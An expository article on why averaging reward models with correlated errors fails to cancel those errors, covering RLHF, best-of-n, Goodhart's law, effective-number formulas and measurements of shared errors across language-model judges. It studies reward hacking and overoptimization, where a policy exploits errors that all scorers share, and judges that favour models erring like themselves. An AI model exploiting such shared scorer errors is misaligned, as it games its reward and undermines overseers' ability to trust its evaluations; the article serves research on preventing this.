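# Why adding reward models with correlated errors does not cancel the errors

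## Reward models, their errors, and adding them up

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers train reward models on judgments from people or other AI systems, then train a chatbot to produce responses that get high numbers. This method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when ChatGPT was released. Every reward model makes mistakes, so developers often train several and add or average their scores, hoping the mistakes will cancel. This largely cancels mistakes that differ from one reward model to the next, but not mistakes that all of them make on the same response, and further training can go on exploiting those.

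### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model towards the responses that scored well.

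The preferences usually come as comparisons: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers could ask for grades instead, but Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, point out that different raters may grade similar responses inconsistently, which makes a poor target for training. To build the reward model, a developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, feeds it the prompt and the response as one sequence, and reads off its internal representation at the last position. A final layer turns that list of numbers into a single score r. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

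P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and the raw scores of two separately trained models can't simply be added. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the language model's average score before optimization is 0. Training also differs slightly from use, because the reward model learns from pairs of responses but later scores responses one at a time, and many of those will be unlike any in the comparisons.

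### Optimizing a policy against the score

Researchers call the language model being optimized the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here each action is the next piece of text. The base policy is the model before optimization.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, but each answer takes n responses' worth of computation.

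Reinforcement learning does change the language model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, thousands of times over. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, caps the change in any one update. Developers often subtract a penalty as well, so that the training maximizes the average, over the policy's own responses y, of

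r(y) − β · [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀(y) is the probability under the base policy, and β sets how much the penalty counts. A response that the policy now writes eight times as often as before costs β times log 8, or about 2.1β. The average of the bracket is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from the base policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they part, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.

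Best-of-n moves away from the base policy too, by an amount one can work out on paper. Let u be the share of the base policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single draw, u falls evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), which means that a response at the very top becomes n times as likely as before while responses near the bottom all but vanish. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

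KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula does not depend on the reward model, so the KL divergence from the base policy is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 samples and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, whatever the reward model measures. The formula is exact when no two draws tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound for any n and any prompt. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect on the scores, so KL divergence is a fair measure of how strongly one method has optimized but a poor way to compare two methods.

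The same experiments showed why one would limit the distance. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. This is called overoptimization, which means pushing a score up past the point where true quality begins to fall. Lambert attributes it to the reward being "at best a proxy objective", so he treats some restraint on the optimization as a requirement of the method.

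### Two kinds of error

Write q for the true quality of a response, the thing the scores should measure. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study panels of reward models and split the mistakes of each model into two parts. With J reward models, the score of model number j is

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here c is the shared error, the part of the mistake that all J models make on this response, and u_j is the idiosyncratic error, the part that only model j makes. Both average to zero over the policy's ordinary responses, and they are independent of each other. The variance of c is a², and the variance of each u_j is b².

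Before making this split, Afrin and Shihab put all models on a common scale, because the raw scores have arbitrary zero points and spreads. They subtract a typical value from each model's scores and divide by a typical spread, both estimated on data that they use for nothing else. They also set aside any constant that a model adds to every response to a given prompt. Such a constant raises all the candidates' scores equally, so it cannot change which of them wins. The shared error c can change the winner because it differs from response to response.

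An invented example shows both kinds of error. Someone asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt. One response is a short, fluent history of winemaking, which is useless to them. Another contains the right advice, but surrounded by an introduction, general laundry tips, two disclaimers and a summary. Three reward models score both responses, along with a concise, correct answer for comparison.

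| Response | True quality q | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic history | −1.0 | 1.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Padded advice | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Concise advice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Model 1 overrates the history by 2.7 points, perhaps because its training comparisons happened to contain many polished essays. The other two models score the history about right, so this error is idiosyncratic. All three models overrate the padded advice by about 1.3 points, which is a shared error. A developer who used Model 1 alone would pick the history, the worst of the three responses. Averaging the three models correctly moves the history to last place, but the padded advice now beats the concise answer, which is the best response.

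Adding more models of the same sort would not rescue it. Averaging the formula above over all J models gives

average score = q + c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_J)/J

With thirty models, 29 of them scoring the history about right, the error on the history would shrink from 0.9 to 0.09, but the error on the padded answer would stay at 1.3. The variance of the average's error can fall to a² but no lower. Averaging cannot separate c from q, because every score contains both in full.

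### Why people add scores, and what they add

Adding the scores of several reward models can help because, if the models make different mistakes, a response cannot succeed by exploiting just one of them. A perfect reward model is out of reach, as Xiao and Zhu note, but several imperfect ones are easy to obtain, and their sum is still a single number, which is all that best-of-n or reinforcement learning needs. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), combining several reward models almost always helped compared with using one. However, plain averaging still led to overoptimization under best-of-n when the training comparisons contained 25% label noise.

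A composite reward is any single number made by adding or averaging several scores. Xiao and Zhu give the general form as a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_J r_J

and suggest several places to find the components. One can train reward models on different subsets of the data or on different data sources, one can take ready-made language models and let them do the scoring, or one can train separate models for separate aspects of a response, such as its factual accuracy and its completeness. The formula is the same in every case, and this is probably why people so readily confuse two practices that have little else in common.

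In an ensemble, all the components are meant to measure the same quality. The weights, usually 1/J each, add up to one so that the weighted sum includes q at its full size. When two components disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, and averaging their scores is a sensible way to resolve the disagreement. The reward models in the table form an ensemble.

Scores for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity, can disagree without either being wrong. A correct ten-page proof deserves a high score for correctness and a low one for brevity. Each score estimates a different true quality, q₁ for correctness and q₂ for brevity, so their weighted sum estimates w₁q₁ + w₂q₂. The developer chooses the weights according to how much correctness to give up for a shorter answer. If the correctness score is wrong about a response, the brevity score provides no second estimate of correctness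 to average with it. The brevity score may even be wrong about the same responses for different reasons.

Adding a brevity score to the three models in the table would lower the padded advice's total, and with enough weight on brevity the concise answer would win. The shared error of 1.3 would remain. The developer would have offset it by changing the target, which requires knowing that padding is the problem, and too much weight on brevity would reward answers that are too short to be useful.

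### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people optimize an imperfect measure. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands an earlier list by Garrabrant and distinguishes four ways this happens. It assumes a goal that people cannot observe directly and a proxy that they can.

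Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the winner's true value is lower than its score. A college that admits the ten best performers on a single exam will get able students who were also, on the whole, lucky that day. Their average will drop on a second exam, though they will still tend to beat the rejected applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

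Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to score longer answers higher. At some length beyond those in the data, extra length stops helping, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this kind of failure. The learned relationship may always have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change at extreme values.

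In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks although they have learned no more. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with its own aims, who knows which measure is in use and games it.

For sums of reward models, the regressional and extremal forms matter most. In the regressional form, both kinds of error in the table act as noise, and averaging removes much of the idiosyncratic part. Averaging helps less with extremal failures. If every member of an ensemble was trained on comparisons in which longer answers were better, they will all keep rewarding length where it no longer indicates quality. Experiments have found padded answers that every member of an ensemble overrates.

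### What decides how much the shared error matters

Averaging reward models reduces the errors they don't share but leaves the shared ones in place, and a policy optimized hard enough against the average will find the responses where the shared errors are largest. Whether this matters in a given case depends on how large the shared errors are and how hard the policy is optimized.

A shared error does harm only when it is large enough to make a worse answer outscore a better one. If the three models had overrated the padded advice by 0.5 instead of 1.3, its average score would have been 0.7, and the concise answer would have won with 1.0.

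The harm from a shared error depends on the optimization pressure. Suppose the base policy writes the padded answer once in every 200 attempts and the concise one far more often. With best-of-4 sampling, the padded answer appears among the candidates about 2% of the time, and the average of the three models does nearly as well as a perfect judge would. With best-of-1,000, it appears more than 99% of the time, and it beats the concise answer whenever it appears. The reward models and their errors are the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update makes padded answers more common, and the next round can then include some that are longer than anything the base policy would have written.

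## How much error an average removes

Averaging several reward models gives a smaller error than using a single model of the same kind. The reduction can be calculated from the size of a typical error and how strongly two models' errors correlate across responses.

### The variance of an average

Let e_j be the error of reward model j on a response, so that e_j = c + u_j in the notation above. The errors average to zero over the base policy's ordinary responses, so the variance of e_j is the average of its square. We write σ² for this variance and assume for now that it is the same for all J models. The covariance of two models' errors is the average of their product, e_j × e_k. It is large when both models overrate the same responses and underrate the same responses, and zero when their errors are unrelated. The covariance equals ρσ², where ρ is the error correlation.

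The ensemble's error is (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_J)/J. To find its variance, first square the sum in the brackets. This produces J² products. In J of them an error multiplies itself, and each of these averages σ². In the other J(J − 1), the errors of two different models multiply each other, and each of these averages ρσ². So

variance of the sum = Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²

Dividing a quantity by J divides its variance by J², which gives the variance v of the averaged error:

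v = σ²/J + ρσ²(J − 1)/J = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The term σ²(1 − ρ)/J shrinks towards zero as a developer adds models, but σ²ρ stays the same because it does not contain J.

These parts match the two kinds of error. The errors of any two models share only c, so their covariance is a², the variance of c. Hence a² = ρσ², b² = (1 − ρ)σ², and v = a² + b²/J. The proof does not depend on this split. Afrin and Shihab assume only that the variances are equal, and take ρ to be the average correlation over all pairs of models, so the formula is exact even if some pairs have more strongly correlated errors than others.

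The table gives v for σ² = 1, with unrelated errors and with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the square root of v, the typical size of the error in points of score.

| Models J | v if ρ = 0 | v if ρ = 0.5 | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, v = 1/J, so averaging eight models cuts the error variance to an eighth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight models leaves more than half the variance, and v never falls below 0.5 however many models are added.

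*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) works out how this affects a choice between two answers when the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose the right answer is better by 1 point, and each model's estimate of that gap has an error variance of 1. A single model then picks the right answer 84% of the time. Averaging eight models with uncorrelated errors raises this to 99.8%, but averaging eight whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises it to only 91%, and an unlimited number with that correlation would reach 92%.

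### The effective number of models

One can restate v as a number of models. If m models with independent errors would give the same variance as the J correlated ones, then

σ²/m = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

and solving for m gives

m = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Averaging J reward models whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. At ρ = 0.5, this effective number of models is 1.33 for two models, 1.6 for four and 1.78 for eight. The formula equals 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), so the effective number rises towards 1/ρ as J grows. That limit is 2 at a correlation of 0.5, 5 at 0.2 and 10 at 0.1.

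The same arithmetic applies to language models that judge by giving verdicts instead of scores, if a right verdict counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine such judges, from seven model families, on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. Panels of five drawn from the nine were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, so the last four added only 0.22.

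The gain from one more model follows from the formula for v. Going from J models to J + 1 changes only the part that contains J, so v falls by

σ²(1 − ρ)(1/J − 1/(J + 1)) = σ²(1 − ρ)/(J(J + 1))

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the second model lowers the variance of the average by 0.25, the third by 0.083, and the ninth by 0.007. The total reduction from adding models can't exceed σ²(1 − ρ), so the variance never falls below ρσ². Getting within 10% of that floor takes 10(1 − ρ)/ρ models, which is ten at a correlation of 0.5 and forty at 0.2.

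Lowering the correlation can reduce error more than adding models. With eight models and ρ = 0.5, v is 0.5625. Lowering ρ to 0.4 would reduce v to 0.475, while adding models at ρ = 0.5 could never bring v below 0.5.

The 1/ρ ceiling assumes that each new model is as correlated with the existing ones as they are with each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) prove the ceiling for this case in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and caution that it is not a general bound. In their data, six of the most capable commercial judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not have raised that above about 2.3. But adding five small open-weight models, whose errors had little in common with those of the six, raised the effective number to 3.83.

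Three of the strongest judges made a better panel than those eleven, though they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. By majority vote, the three picked the better response in 93.3% of 400 comparisons and the eleven in 91.5%. The small models among the eleven were often wrong. The effective number compares an ensemble with independent models of the same average accuracy, so it does not measure that accuracy. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their main panel of ten judges, which was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They note that this figure does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote and does not mean that three or four of the judges could replace the ten.

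### Where the formula comes from

The formula is much older than reward models. Survey statisticians worked with it because interviewers rarely question people scattered at random over a country. To save travel, they pick some villages and interview several households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so twenty households in one village tell the researcher less than twenty households in twenty villages. As Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, the statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the ratio between the variance of an estimate from such a survey and the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. With b households per village and a correlation of ρ between households in the same village, the design effect is

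1 + (b − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. With twenty households per village and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 2,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,026 independent ones. The same formula gives the effective number of reward models, with models in place of households and the response they score in place of the village. Survey researchers can reduce the problem by visiting more villages, because what neighbours share differs from village to village. An ensemble that scores a single response is like a survey of a single village, because all its models share the same c and averaging their scores does not reduce it.

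Kish later extended the formula, largely by intuition, to surveys that weight some answers more than others. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived the extended version from the assumptions used here, equal variances and one common correlation within each cluster. They found that Kish's figure is an upper bound on the true design effect when clusters are of equal size.

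Forecasting has the same problem. Ten economists who predict inflation from the same official statistics will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and so will their average. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources with correlated errors is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. They describe the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low", and the value of each further source can fall quickly. In finance, ρσ² is the risk that diversification cannot remove. Spreading money equally over more shares reduces the risk specific to each company but not the risk that affects the whole market.

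In machine learning, the formula appears in the theory of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives the textbook form, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N for N trees. According to *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026), the trees' predictions are correlated even though a separate random process generates each tree, because all the trees learn from the same dataset and one observation can influence many of them. Reward models that learn from the same human comparisons can also have correlated errors for a similar reason.

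### Unequal errors and unequal weights

Real reward models differ in accuracy, and a developer may give them different weights. Write w for the list of weights, which again add up to one. Write Σ for a table with J rows and J columns. The entry in row j and column k is the covariance of e_j and e_k, and the diagonal holds each model's own variance. The variance of the weighted error is then

v = wᵀΣw

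This is shorthand for multiplying every entry of the table by the weight for its row and the weight for its column, then adding up all the results. For two models with variances σ₁² and σ₂² it comes to

v = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

With equal weights, v is the sum of all the entries divided by J². If the variances are also equal, this reduces to the formula from the beginning of the section.

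The general form shows that averaging can increase the error. Suppose Model 1 has an error variance of 1, Model 2 has a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The plain average has a variance of (1 + 4 + 0.8)/4 = 1.45, which is higher than Model 1's. The best weights, 6/7 on Model 1 and 1/7 on Model 2, reduce the variance to 0.91, slightly below Model 1's.

Sometimes even the best weights don't help. For two forecasts, *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that a combination with no negative weights can beat both only if ρ is below the smaller of σ₁/σ₂ and σ₂/σ₁. In the example the smaller ratio is 1/2, so if the correlation were 0.5 or more, the developer would do best to drop Model 2. This requires knowing Σ, which developers have to estimate from responses whose quality they can check.

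### Negative correlation

If ρ is negative, the models tend to err in opposite directions, and their average can be better than an average of independent models. Averaging four models with a correlation of −0.2 removes as much error as averaging ten independent ones. If one reward model overrates long answers, another underrates them by exactly as much, and neither has other errors, their errors have a correlation of −1 and cancel completely. Their average is then correct on every response.

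This does not extend to large ensembles whose members all disagree with each other. A variance cannot be negative, so the formula for v requires 1 + (J − 1)ρ to be at least zero, which means that

ρ ≥ −1/(J − 1)

The lowest possible average correlation between pairs of models' errors is −1 for two models, −0.5 for three, −0.125 for nine and −0.01 for 101. It rises toward zero because three or more models cannot all err in opposite directions. If Models 1 and 3 both err in the opposite direction to Model 2, they err in the same direction as each other.

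When ρ, the average correlation between pairs of models, is at its lowest possible value, the errors cancel completely, even if many pairs are positively correlated. Suppose four models overrate long answers and four others underrate them by the same amount. Models in the same group have a correlation of 1, and models in different groups have a correlation of −1. The average over all pairs is −1/7, the lowest possible for eight models, so the length errors cancel. A developer would have to know about the length error to build such an ensemble.

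Without such a deliberate construction, an average correlation well below zero is unlikely. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. A shared error c can only raise the correlation, since its variance a² cannot be negative. Hossain and colleagues found some negatively correlated pairs among their judges, but the average over each panel was positive. For household surveys, Kalton and colleagues likewise call a negative correlation theoretically possible but unlikely in practice, although estimates from small samples are often negative by chance.

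### Adding instead of averaging

Some developers add the reward models' scores and others average them. The sum of J scores is J times their average, so both rank any set of responses in the same order, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response with either.

Summing the scores instead of averaging them raises the error variance from v to J²v. For the eight models in the table, the variance rises from 0.5625 to 36, so the typical error rises from 0.75 points to 6. But the lead of a response that is truly 1 point better than another also rises, from 1 point to 8. The error is three quarters of the lead in both cases, so summing neither makes the errors more harmful nor cancels more of them.

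Adding scores is equivalent to averaging them as long as only the ranking of the responses matters. Wang and colleagues note that the overall size of the weights does not affect a method that picks the top-scoring response, but does affect one that samples responses with probabilities based on their scores. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, adding J scores instead of averaging them has the same effect as dividing β by J.

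### Typical responses and selected responses

The formula for v describes the error on a response drawn at random from the base policy. Optimization favours responses with positive errors, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Afrin and Shihab treat the formula only as a starting point because the harm from reward hacking depends on the response that the search selects. After reinforcement learning, the policy produces different responses, for which σ² and ρ may differ from the values the developer measured.

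Even for a fixed policy, v does not determine how large the worst errors are. Eight models with a correlation of 0.5 have v = 0.5625. Their average would have that variance if it were off by 0.75 on every response, too high half the time and too low the other half. It would also have that variance if it were exactly right on 99% of responses and off by 7.5 on the rest, again in either direction. With best-of-1,000 sampling, the largest error among the candidates would be 0.75 in the first case and almost certainly 7.5 in the second.

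## Where shared errors come from and how large they are

Averaging several reward models cannot bring the error variance below ρσ², the part the models share. The shared part is a fraction ρ of each model's error variance, and it can be small or large depending on how developers built the models.

### How reward models come to share errors

One source of shared error is pretraining, in which the underlying language model learns from a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the same public web pages, whichever company does the training. If a medical myth appears on thousands of pages and its correction on only a few, models from several companies will tend to overrate answers that repeat the myth. The models also tend to lack the same knowledge. When few people have written about a subject, no model can check an answer's content, so all of them score it by how it sounds. Reward models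 built on a single pretrained model have even more in common, and ensembles do better when their members differ in pretraining seed, which sets the random numbers used to start pretraining.

The preference comparisons are another source of shared errors. Some of the mistakes in them are slips, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data learn from different slips, so these errors are largely idiosyncratic. But raters also have habits, which affect every subset of the data. If raters in a hurry prefer a confident answer to a hesitant but correct one, each reward model learns that preference as if it were quality, and more comparisons from the same raters only make the models learn it more precisely. Replacing the raters with a language model may not help. Language models that judge text often favour wordy answers, and researchers have sometimes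 found the same bias in human annotators, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Reward models can share an error even when the raters are always right. Suppose that, among pairs of answers that a reward model cannot otherwise tell apart, the longer answer is better 65% of the time because longer answers in the data usually contain more information. The Bradley-Terry formula fits those pairs best when the longer answer scores log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, points higher. Every model trained on these comparisons will learn a similar bonus for length, and all of them will pick the wrong answer in the 35% of pairs where the shorter one is better. The same can happen with bullet points, a polite tone or anything else that usually goes with quality and is easier to detect. A model loses the bonus only to the extent that it learns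 to recognize what made the longer answers better.

Many scoring rules fit the training comparisons equally well but score other responses differently. The rule a network learns depends partly on its size and its architecture, or internal design. Two networks with the same architecture are therefore more likely to score those other responses the same way. If that architecture handles long texts poorly, both will miss a contradiction between the first page of an answer and the last.

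Ready-made language models used as judges follow written instructions, so a flaw in the instructions can affect every judge that receives them. If the prompt covers helpfulness but not factual accuracy, every judge may overrate a fluent wrong answer. The wording of a prompt can change a judge's verdicts considerably. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 judged answers to factual questions, and its agreement with human annotators was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.52 with a prompt that had no worked examples and rose to about 0.73 after changes to the prompt.

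### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest measurement of shared errors is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two existing leaderboards. The data include 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the paper reports how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

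Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well a résumé fitted a job description in 1,800 pairings. This is closer to what a reward model does, because the output is a number. They rated 450 of the pairings by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. In their regression, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistakes in the hand ratings probably account for some of that, since they make every model appear to err in the same direction. If ρ were 0.65, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones.

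Studies of right and wrong answers find somewhat lower values. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 everyday calculation problems, and the correlations between their results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, with a judge counted as wrong when its verdict differed from that of most of 100 human annotators. The same judges also chose between two responses in 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.44. Human annotators also share errors, but less, since ten human labels on an item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, and the nine language models to between 2.2 and 2.5.

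Models from different companies share slightly fewer errors than models from the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found a baseline agreement of 40% between two models with different companies and architectures. A shared company added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and found correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder benchmark, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

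Shared pretraining data is a likely reason why so much correlation remains, but none of these studies varied the pretraining data while holding everything else fixed. Models from different companies can also have a common origin. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

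In Kohli's experiment, rewording the judges' prompt, reordering the possible labels, and making the judges' output more random all left the correlation between their errors at 0.39 to 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. All nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would have made their errors less alike.

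A reward model can also share mistakes with the policy it scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the policy will mark it as correct. If a developer builds the policy and all the reward models from similar language models, the whole ensemble shares these errors.

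### Whether more capable models err more alike

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate, their agreement on wrong answers rose from 60% to about 74%. On the résumé task, the same increase in accuracy raised the correlation of their errors by about 0.09.

Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

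κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.65. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing architecture might not be enough to reverse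 it.

The trend has other possible explanations. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and this affects accurate models most. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may be more likely to choose the closer ones.

Even if the trend is real, more capable reward models can make a better ensemble. Suppose an upgrade cuts σ² from 1 to 0.6 and raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.6. The floor ρσ² falls from 0.40 to 0.36, so the upgraded ensemble is better, although averaging now removes a smaller share of each model's error. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

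### Why pairwise correlation does not give the chance that all models fail

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models overrate the same response. Suppose three judges each give a verdict on 100 responses, and consider two ways their mistakes could be distributed.

| Number of responses that | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| all three judge wrongly | 10 | 0 |
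| exactly two judge wrongly | 0 | 30 |
| exactly one judges wrongly | 30 | 0 |
| none judges wrongly | 60 | 70 |

In both cases, each judge is wrong on 20% of responses and each pair of judges is wrong together on 10%, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375. The variance of the averaged error, v, is 0.093 in both. But in Case A all three judges are wrong together on 10% of responses, so a policy optimized against them can find responses that all three get wrong. In Case B at least one judge is right about each response.

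Error rates and pairwise correlations determine how often two models fail together, but Chen proves that they do not determine how often three or more all fail. The gap between the predicted and actual rates can grow with the number of models. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently on 15% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 7.1% of questions and three on 5.3%, and adding more models never brings the rate below 5%. A forecast that assumes bell-curve errors with the same pairwise correlation falls towards zero as models are added.

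Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. A program checked each final answer against the correct one. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A bell-curve statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Its predictions matched the observed rate for pairs but fell further below it as the groups grew. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen found a similar excess on programming problems, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63. He did not measure whether more capable models have more correlated errors, but the newest models in the pool failed on the same problems as the rest.

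Question format had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by all 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions and had the models write their own answers, they all failed on the same 10. Guessing explains much of the difference, because if 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss any given question is about one in three million. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so some of the 10 failures may be grading mistakes.

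### How far these results apply to reward scores

Most of these measurements concern answers or verdicts, not continuous scores. Kim and colleagues' 60% is a rate of agreement on wrong options, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula for v. Goel and colleagues' κ also measures agreement. Kohli's 0.39 is a true error correlation, but for right and wrong verdicts, and the correlation between the underlying scores could be higher or lower.

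The correlation between verdicts could be lower than the correlation between scores because a verdict discards information. If two models' score errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, recording only whether each error is positive or negative gives a correlation of 0.33. In Chen's mathematics data, the correlation between right-or-wrong results averaged 0.53, while the estimated correlation of the bell-curve variables behind them was 0.78.

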